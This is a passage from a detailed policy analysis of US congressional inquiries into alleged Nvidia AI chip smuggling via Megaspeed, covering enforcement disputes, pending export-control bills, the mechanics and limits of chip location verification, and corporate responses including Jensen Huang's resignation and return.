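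CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported former officials' allegations of failures to act on evidence of smuggling. The story appeared on 16 November, the same day the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice issued a joint statement saying they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in public reporting.

The departments credited Lutnick's staff with detecting Megaspeed through "proactive monitoring". They said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

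Those figures do not refute the former officials' account. A department could charge 17 people while leaving dozens of other cases untouched, and some of the 17 may have been charged because investigators went to the FBI. The penalties are also a poor guide to chip smuggling. Gerut reported nearly $420 million of semiconductor-related penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, but about $347 million of that came from Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which had transferred chip-design technology.

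Current enforcement is difficult to compare with that of earlier years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025) counted 26 criminal cases from a joint strike force on sensitive technology, but that total covers sanctions and other smuggling as well as chips, so it can't be compared with six semiconductor investigations.

The former officials' account needs checking too. Some officials leave on bad terms, and BIS did not stop all its work in 2025, when it carried out the Texas operation and the June check at Megaspeed. To test the claim, Congress would need to know how many chip cases BIS opened, closed and passed to other agencies each year, and who approved each decision to stop. Under the Export Control Reform Act, Meeks can ask BIS for that information himself.

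Kamlager-Dove's office also asked Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm Lutnick used to run, whether interests linked to his family had affected his response to chip smuggling, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes reported that the firm held about $310 million of Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026. Financial firms hold shares in large companies for many reasons, including for clients, so the figure justifies a question but doesn't show that Lutnick did anything wrong.

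Senators of both parties are pressing Lutnick. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Scott, a Republican, originally called Lutnick to testify on 10 December, but CBS News has since given the date as 17 December. Lutnick will face questions about Nvidia's sales to China, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (Scripps News, 2026). The most useful questions would be about Kessler, including what he knew of the Megaspeed case when Teter called and who approved the consultation on the H200.

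### BIS's staff and budget

Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS to combat illegal technology exports, which brought the bureau's annual budget to about $235 million. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. According to Gerut, this would double the workforce devoted to export controls, which implies about 540 positions now.

Those people also write rules and process licences, so only some of them look for smugglers. The whole $450 million would be about a tenth of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. The new money also pays for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. Officers abroad are especially useful for checking end users because they can visit a site more than once.

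The inquiries may have helped BIS get its funding increase, but they were not the only reason. Complaints that the bureau lacked money for overseas inspections predate the DeepSeek report, and its work on Russia had grown greatly since 2022.

New posts do not immediately replace lost experience. The Wire China described a steady exodus of staff since the start of 2025 and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on China's technology. If the former officials who spoke to CBS are right, money was not the main problem in 2025, and even twice as many investigators would close few cases if the agency's leaders delayed them.

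### Do the inquiries help enforcement or get in its way?

Supporters can point out that in the autumn of 2026, within weeks of the first House letter, BIS blacklisted a company it had been investigating for about two years, and two departments that rarely discuss open cases published a timeline of one. Officials behave differently when they expect to explain their decisions in public. That pressure is most useful if CBS's sources are right that investigators cannot persuade their own managers, because then someone outside the department needs to ask about stalled cases.

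The inquiries had much less effect when the White House had already decided on a policy. The administration reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200 despite the Select Committee's objections.

Publicity can also warn suspects, who can then destroy records or leave the country. According to The Straits Times, a message discussed in the December indictment linked to a 2025 New York Times article about Alice Huang, so at least some of the alleged conspirators were following the coverage. They would have learned much the same from a senator's letter. There is no public evidence that an inquiry caused any suspect to do either, and Chang was already a fugitive before the House chairmen wrote to Nvidia.

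Public testimony can also complicate trials, because defence lawyers can look for differences between the accounts given in each interview. Lawyers for the Supermicro defendants might quote Jensen Huang's sworn statement that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Giving a witness immunity poses a greater danger. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Huang and Teter appeared voluntarily, so the committees have avoided that problem so far.

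Partisanship may influence what members investigate and publish, though the record is mixed. Republicans have concentrated on Nvidia and Alice Huang, and Democrats on Lutnick and his family's finances. After the December indictment, the House Select Committee on the CCP published Moolenaar's reaction and stated in the headline that such indictments help protect the country. But the Republican majority on the Foreign Affairs Committee published Teter's account of Kessler and the H200 conditions, which embarrassed a Republican administration. The heading on that account was exaggerated, but readers could check it against the summary underneath, and later against the full transcript.

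## Which laws have the inquiries prompted, and would they close the gaps in the evidence?

None of the chip bills that lawmakers have tied to the inquiries is law, but Congress is close to passing three of them: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. All three are in the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. The House could vote on it within days, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

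Lawmakers had written all three bills months before they questioned Jensen Huang in December. The Chip Security Act has the clearest link to an earlier inquiry, the one into DeepSeek. It would also do the most to improve the evidence, by requiring checks on where chips are after a sale. But it would apply mainly to future exports, so it would do little to help find the chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed.

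### Where do the bills stand?

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Lawmakers therefore often attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own.

In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the three chip bills to the Senate's defence bill, S. 4784, through a manager's amendment (a package of agreed changes), according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). But on 23 July the Senate withdrew the motion to take up S. 4784, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. By mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill, while in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

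Leaders of both chambers then negotiated a single text. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed for the chip measures, and he gave it on 3 December. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

| Bill | Furthest point reached by 9 December 2026 | In the negotiated defence bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, March 2026 | Yes |
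| AI OVERWATCH Act | Approved by the same committee, January 2026 | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Approved by the same committee | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House, January 2026 | In part: the bill would require a licence for remote access |
| GAIN AI Act | Passed the Senate in October 2025, inside the previous year's defence bill | No: negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
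| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (rewards for whistleblowers) | Introduced in the Senate, April 2025 | Not one of the three chip bills |

The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a committee vote of 42 to 0 in favor of the bill. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22.

### Which bills came out of an inquiry?

The Select Committee says the Chip Security Act responds to concerns in its DeepSeek report, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026). The dates fit, since members introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, four weeks after the report. But researchers had been proposing location checks for AI chips since at least early 2024, so the inquiry probably gave the bill's sponsors an argument for location checks rather than the idea.

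The bill then waited ten months for a committee vote, which came on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the first Supermicro indictment. The indictment had given the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The prosecution probably did more than the DeepSeek report to get the bill through committee.

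The other bills have weaker links to the inquiries. The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the same month President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. The whistleblower bill dates from the same month as the DeepSeek report, so its sponsors had probably begun drafting it before the report came out. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment and addresses the complaint in the Select Committee's October 2025 report that American, Dutch and Japanese rules differ.

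The late-2026 inquiries may have affected whether the bills survived. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the bills had been in preparation for months and that criticism of Huang and Nvidia "propelled" lawmakers to back them. But Scott approved the package shortly before he opened the Senate hearing, so nothing Huang said there can have persuaded him, though the House interviews on the two previous days could have.

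On 2 December, Moolenaar said the interviews showed "exactly why" Congress had to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. He and Mast repeated the demand when they released Huang's transcript, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Neither statement includes an example of a provision that lawmakers added because of something a witness said.

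The scandal more likely weakened the bills' main opponent. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying that got the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. At the December hearing Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the act, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia and its rival AMD were trying the same thing again as late as September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. By 30 November Nvidia was expressing "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips it could export and in what quantities. With its chief executive about to testify under oath, Nvidia was in a poor position to lobby against the bills, although they might have survived anyway.

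### How can a server tell where a chip is?

Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is after it has been sold. The best-known method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside each chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
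4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
5. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so:

0.005 seconds × 200,000 kilometres per second = 1,000 kilometres

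The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every piece of equipment on the route adds delay.

If the server is in Singapore, a reply from Hainan, China's southernmost province, would take at least 20 milliseconds because Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore be good evidence that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre had not gone to mainland China.

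A slow reply is weaker evidence of where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China, but a chip in Malaysia on a congested network could give the same result. The method can show that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside, so investigators would treat a slow reply as a reason to visit.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal's round trip over that distance takes only a third of a millisecond, so even a small network delay spoils the measurement. The check could place a server in the southern Malaysian state of Johor but might not show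 which of several neighbouring data centres held it. It would also work badly near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even if a chip replied to a server there within 2 milliseconds, it could be on either side of the border.

### What can defeat the check?

The simplest way to avoid a location check is to leave the chip switched off. A chip with no outside connection cannot respond either. A check would have received no response from the boxed hardware that US officials saw at Megaspeed in 2024. Regulators would need a rule about how long a chip may go without responding before someone has to inspect it.

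Passing the messages through another computer doesn't help a smuggler much, because the detour slows the reply. But a smuggler who stole the chip's secret key could have a machine near the landmark answer in the chip's place. Voltgrid News cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

Nvidia's current tool also leaves out Hopper chips such as the H100, H800 and H200, because it uses signed reports that only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support. Megaspeed's imports included tens of thousands of chips older than Blackwell.

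Nor does location identify the user. A Blackwell in Malaysia would pass every check while a developer in Beijing trained a model on it.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and customers could choose whether to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a May blog post in which Nvidia promoted the software as a way for customers to see all their GPUs, monitor their condition and confirm that nobody had tampered with them. The software estimates location from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

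On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It may already have begun doing so in Southeast Asia. Earlier that month Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

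Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 chips Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. The tool also helps customers show BIS where their chips are, which makes it more useful to honest customers than for catching dishonest ones. To use it against smuggling, Nvidia would have to stop supplying companies whose chips go missing from the system.

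Nvidia and its industry have resisted accepting a legal duty, which is different from requiring customers to install software. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that chips should not have "kill switches" or back doors because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a strong objection to a device that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but a weaker one to a location check, which needs only a signed reply and does not require giving anyone control of the chip. Badly written software for the check could still create a security hole.

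The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

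Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, at least for newer chips. But running the software with willing customers is easier than making it work against an owner who is trying to cheat, and nobody has published a large test of whether it works against such owners.

### What would the bills add to the evidence?

| Missing fact | Bill | What investigators would gain | What they still would not know |
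|---|---|---|---|
| Location after sale | Chip Security Act | Location checks or stock counts | Who was using the chips |
| Identity of the remote user | Remote Access Security Act, or the defence bill's own provision | The customer's name on a licence application | Which model the customer trained |
| Volume of licensed sales | AI OVERWATCH Act | Notice to Congress before sales go ahead | Anything about unlicensed sales |
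| Knowledge inside a company | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Documents and testimony from insiders | Whatever no insider reports |

The Chip Security Act's rules on tracking chips have become more flexible since 2025. The original text, published by Congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. By July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed alternatives, including on-site audits and periodic certifications by American companies that all their chips were accounted for. The version the House committee approved in March 2026 gives Commerce a year and lets it choose the method. Faisal describes the version for the defence bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

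Commerce could therefore comply without any signal from a chip. That might not be a bad choice, because auditors can count servers in boxes, which a landmark server can't, but the auditors have to arrive without warning. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move servers. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is a good one, since the December indictment alleges that smugglers deceived US inspectors.

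The March text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. If the final text is similar and the president signs it this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to set the requirement. A chip that has been in a Malaysian warehouse since 2025 would not need a security mechanism unless its owner transferred it. Tracing the roughly 50,000 chips at issue in the Megaspeed case would still depend on inspections, serial numbers and sales records.

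The bill would also make chipmakers report possible diversion to the government, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill. This duty could be almost as useful as the location checks. If Nvidia had been required to report the Megaspeed servers it could not find, BIS would have a dated document showing what the company knew at the time and would not have to rely on Teter's memory.

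BIS currently controls shipments of chips to data centres that serve many Chinese customers. The Remote Access Security Act would let it control remote rental of the chips too, ending the doubt created by its earlier view that the export regulations don't cover cloud services. The defence bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

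BIS would learn from an application who wanted to rent the chips, although a shell company could apply on someone else's behalf. Investigators would still need the cloud operator's logs to connect a customer to a training run. The requirement would come too late to help them establish how DeepSeek obtained Blackwells for its V4 models.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell for at least 18 months, which would last until about mid-2028 if the bill becomes law this month. Such sales already need a licence, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from reversing its policy and allowing them, as it did with the H200. It would do little about smuggling, which is already illegal.

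Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the notices name buyers and quantities, as the notices for foreign arms sales do, committees would know about H200 sales before delivery instead of having to reconstruct them afterwards. The GAIN AI Act would have added little to the evidence about diversion. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, an idea that also appears in the conditions for H200 licences.

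The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that BIS collects because of their information. On a $100 million penalty, that is $10 million to $30 million, enough to tempt a warehouse manager or salesman who has seen incriminating messages. This may be the most useful proposal for proving intent, which trade records and location checks cannot establish. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse in the Texas case. But rewards also attract false reports, and BIS would need staff to check them and managers who let cases proceed.

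### Are the bills worth the cost?

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, or roughly 1 per cent of BIS's present budget each year. Manufacturers and their customers would pay separately for the software and the inspections.

Supporters argue that the checks could lead to more exports. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more generous licensing, which allows diversion. The group argues that with reliable location data, BIS could approve more sales at less risk. FDD Action, another advocacy group, emphasises in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would make existing controls harder to evade.

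Some honest buyers expect delays. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. But he was happy to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval, which lends some support to the advocates' argument.

Foreign buyers may also distrust an American chip that reports its position. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Beijing also objected when the three measures headed for the defence bill, calling US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in raising these objections, but customers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could share the worry about surveillance.

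The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because the company tells investors to expect no revenue from China. The congressional power to block licences could cost it more if H200 sales resume, since Nvidia made $2.4 billion last quarter selling less advanced chips in China. The MATCH Act would matter most to ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, which expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the act so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines there, instead of an outright ban.

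Opponents of export controls, including Jensen Huang, have long argued that the controls help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by leaving them a large market with no American competition. This is a serious argument against banning sales, because a developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips has more reason to buy a rival's chips and help improve them. It is a much weaker argument against location checks, which would not stop Nvidia from making any sale that is lawful today.

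## Have companies changed their conduct?

Nvidia has changed how it checks customers, who oversees compliance and what it tells the public about smuggling. It made the first known change in 2024, before any of the congressional inquiries. It made most of the others in November and December 2026, when Congress, prosecutors, the press and Nvidia's board were all examining the company.

Two data centre owners have dropped Megaspeed, one after press reports and the other after BIS blacklisted the company. There is no sign that the inquiries led Chinese developers to use fewer American chips.

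| Change | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia reportedly asks Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia | By December 2024 | BIS visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in September 2024 |
| Supermicro blocks Megaspeed, by its own account | February 2025 | The same visit |
| Nvidia blocks Megaspeed | June or October 2025 | US investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 |
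| Bridge Data Centres replaces Megaspeed as a tenant | By February 2026 | The New York Times published its investigation in October 2025 |
| Jensen Huang resigns | 12 November 2026 | Press reports in late October, a House letter on 5 November and a board investigation from 8 November |
| Nvidia creates a board committee on export controls | 17 November 2026 | Huang's resignation and the request for his testimony |
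| Huang says he believes Nvidia's chips are being smuggled | 3 December 2026 | A guilty plea in the Supermicro case in October |
| DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix | December 2026 | BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November |

### How Nvidia checks and blocks customers

In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the Nvidia servers they had bought. Gao and Hawkins (2025) note in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the report cited a person close to the Commerce Department, so the department probably knew about the request and may have prompted it. The Select Committee did not write to Nvidia until four months later.

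Nvidia began its own post-shipment checks only in 2025, according to Teter, its general counsel. A seller's audits of its own customers are a fairly weak safeguard, because the seller wants to keep selling to them.

The date Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed is disputed, which makes it harder to say what led to the decision. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, dated the decision to June 2025 while questioning Huang at the Senate hearing. Teter told the House that he ordered the block in October. Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

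If Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June, the most likely cause was the criminal and regulatory investigation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that, according to the Commerce and Justice departments, investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records in May. If Nvidia acted in October, it may have been reacting to the New York Times investigation of 9 October or to Senator Cotton's letter four days later. The Select Committee had requested customer lists before either date, but it was asking about DeepSeek. The House chairmen's letter of November 2026 came too late to have affected the block.

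Deliveries to Megaspeed continued despite the block. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed had stopped buying Nvidia hardware by mid-2025 and dropped a plan to buy another $3.2 billion of systems. Yet $787 million of chips reached it that November, according to customs data.

According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed and that Alice Huang was "not as important" there as she claimed. The first statement may have been true of Nvidia's own sales but misleading about what Megaspeed was still receiving. The second conflicts with the December indictment if Alice Huang is the "Owner-1" it describes.

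Since November 2026, Nvidia has also blocked sales to companies associated with Alice Huang's network. But it may not have told server makers about this block, because Teter's answer about notifying them could refer to either this block or the one in 2025. A server maker that doesn't know about a block could still fill an order from stock.

BIS partly closed that gap on 23 November by putting Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Server makers now need a licence to send controlled chips to those seven companies, regardless of what Nvidia has told them. Nvidia's block therefore matters mainly for companies in the network that BIS did not list.

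Nvidia's checks may not extend to its legal sales in China. Teter told lawmakers he did not know of any checks on H200 chips after they reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*, 2026). Someone else at Nvidia might know of some, though Teter oversaw the trade-compliance team.

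### Why did Huang leave, and why did he come back?

By 30 October 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had told Bloomberg that the company's ties with Megaspeed were routine, and the New York Times had reported allegations about an executive and at least $4.8 billion of purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). The House chairmen asked Huang for a briefing on 5 November.

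Three days later, Nvidia's board began an independent investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and into possible export control breaches, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date* (the newsletter Second Order by TKN, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November. *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that scrutiny of the relationship had forced him out.

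The press reports alone might have led to Huang's removal, since a chief executive's undisclosed affair with a customer's executive is a serious conflict of interest at any company. The chairmen's letter may have led the board to act sooner.

Huang returned after 11 days. On 20 November President Trump said he wanted Huang to get "a second chance", according to China Money Network (2026). Huang later told the House he had informed the board that the administration had offered to reassure it about national security and his legal conduct. The offer came in a phone call with Vice President JD Vance, Ruwitch reported. When Nvidia announced Huang's return, it said the vote was unanimous and the board had received input from "senior levels" of the government.

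Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had argued that Huang's future should depend on whether an investigation found that he knew about smuggling. The board let Huang return before its own investigation was finished and before he had testified to either chamber. Teter told the House committees that he had "personal feelings" about the decision, partly because he believes Huang withheld information from him. The White House had more influence than Congress over Huang's return.

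### Who now oversees compliance at Nvidia?

Nvidia announced its National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, and fellow directors Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are its other members. It will meet at least four times a year and hire outside experts. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business.

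Under the new arrangement, compliance staff can themselves bring the board a decision as large as the halt in sales to Megaspeed. This could fix a problem, because Teter and Huang disagree about when Huang learned of that halt, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026).

Responsibility is still divided at Nvidia, where a customer like Megaspeed could concern several executives. The company is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a different board committee, which handles nominations and governance. In his written statement to the Senate, Huang added that Nvidia had created the post of vice president of global intelligence and that the chief security officer would now report to him.

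The announcements also leave out the details that matter most in practice, such as how many chips a customer may fail to account for before Nvidia stops selling to it. Nvidia's plan to require newer cloud companies abroad to use its tracking software is more likely to produce evidence of where chips are.

The board had several reasons to act. *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance* (Betz, 2026) gives Huang's resignation and tighter American restrictions on chips as the background. The House chairmen announced on the same day that Huang and Teter would testify, so the board may also have wanted something to show Congress.

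### What Nvidia told its investors

On 4 December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that it could not file its quarterly report on time. It had found material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, meaning flaws serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed.

According to Second Order by TKN, senior managers at Nvidia had not reported relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy required, and the company had failed to pass hotline complaints up to the right people. Nvidia withdrew its earlier conclusions about these controls for the financial year to 25 January 2026 and the next two quarters, and its auditor's favourable opinion on them no longer stands.

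Nvidia admitted in the notice that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). Teter had told the House that Jay Puri, who runs Nvidia's worldwide field operations, was among the executives who met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer in 2025.

The filing is better evidence of a change than the new committee, because a company has little reason to admit something so embarrassing to investors unless it must. The filing is also the clearest case of Congress affecting what Nvidia did. Nvidia said Huang's congressional testimony was a factor in the delay (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*). The company decided to withdraw its conclusions on 3 December, the day he appeared before the Senate.

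But the weaknesses concern financial reporting and don't establish that Nvidia broke export rules. According to the notice, Nvidia is also re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to see whether they complied with American rules. Any problem could range from a paperwork error to an unlicensed export.

### What Huang now says about smuggling

Huang once "professed certainty" that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026).

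Under oath on 1 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang no longer denied that smuggling happened. House committee members asked repeatedly whether he stood by his 2025 remark that there was "no evidence" of diversion. He would not say and pointed instead to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reported that the top House Republican in the inquiry said Huang had "recanted".

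That slightly overstated the House testimony. Meeks also took Huang to be acknowledging that China had received diverted chips, but EconoTimes pointed out that those chips were not necessarily Nvidia's. Huang resolved this two days later, when he told the Senate he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

He has not changed his position on Megaspeed. When Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Five days later, prosecutors alleged that men working on Megaspeed's behalf had diverted chips there.

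The oath is a more likely reason for Huang's change of wording in December than the guilty plea by one defendant in the Supermicro case in October. The plea had made the facts harder to deny, but the first indictment in that case had been public since March, and Huang was still describing Nvidia's ties with Megaspeed as routine in late October. Warren also raised the possibility of securities violations.

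The admission may also affect how Nvidia has to behave, because deliberate ignorance is no defence under the export regulations. Now that its chief executive has said smugglers are moving its chips, Nvidia will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to look closely at an unusual customer.

### Supermicro and Dell

Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, two months before the Select Committee opened its inquiry and at least four months before Nvidia's block. It may have been the first company to act. But prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, arranged a large order for Megaspeed that spring through a front company. If the allegation is true, the block did not stop people inside Supermicro who knew how to avoid it.

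The fraud case in Singapore involves a different weakness, as police accuse several people of misleading the suppliers of Dell and Supermicro servers about who would use them. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and in March 2025 Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said the authorities did not know whether they had gone any further. According to Gao and Hawkins, he said the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not at another country's request, so Congress did not prompt this case either.

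A server maker that relies on a customer's declaration can't detect this kind of fraud. It would have to check the machines after delivery, as Nvidia reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to do in 2024. Neither company is known to have published how many customers it visited or how many servers it failed to find, so it is impossible to judge how extensive or effective those audits were. The reported request is the only evidence that Dell changed its checks.

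Checks before a sale can stop a smuggler's order, as they did with one of the failed orders in the New York and Atlanta case. But the smuggler can then try another supplier, unless the first one reports the attempt.

### The data centre owners

Zenplayer, an American cloud company, took over the 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia that Bridge Data Centres had set aside for Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that this ended Megaspeed's contract after the US investigation began. Bridge told its lenders about the change in February 2026 but gave no reason.

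Bridge's need to borrow is a likely explanation. The notice to lenders concerned a $2.8 billion credit line, and early in 2026 Bridge was seeking about $6 billion more to expand in Thailand. It also wanted to increase an existing loan for its Malaysian sites to at least $5 billion. A bank considering loans of that size would worry about a major tenant under investigation for smuggling, whether or not the tenant had done anything wrong.

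The decision came four months after the New York Times investigation and nine months before the House chairmen's first letter. Cotton had written about Megaspeed by then, but his letter contained little that lenders couldn't have read in the newspaper. The press and the US investigation probably did much more than Congress to end the lease.

DayOne, which runs another large site in Malaysia, cut ties with Speedmatrix only in December 2026, after Megaspeed had been put on the Entity List and Huang had testified about it in both chambers. The listing seems the more likely cause, because it made any dealings with Megaspeed's companies legally risky.

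Dropping a suspicious tenant protects a data center operator but can make an investigation harder. If Megaspeed had installed machines at Bridge, it had to move them, and inspectors would need to find the new location. Bridge could help by giving investigators the serial numbers of any equipment removed, if it recorded them.

### Have Chinese developers changed where they get chips?

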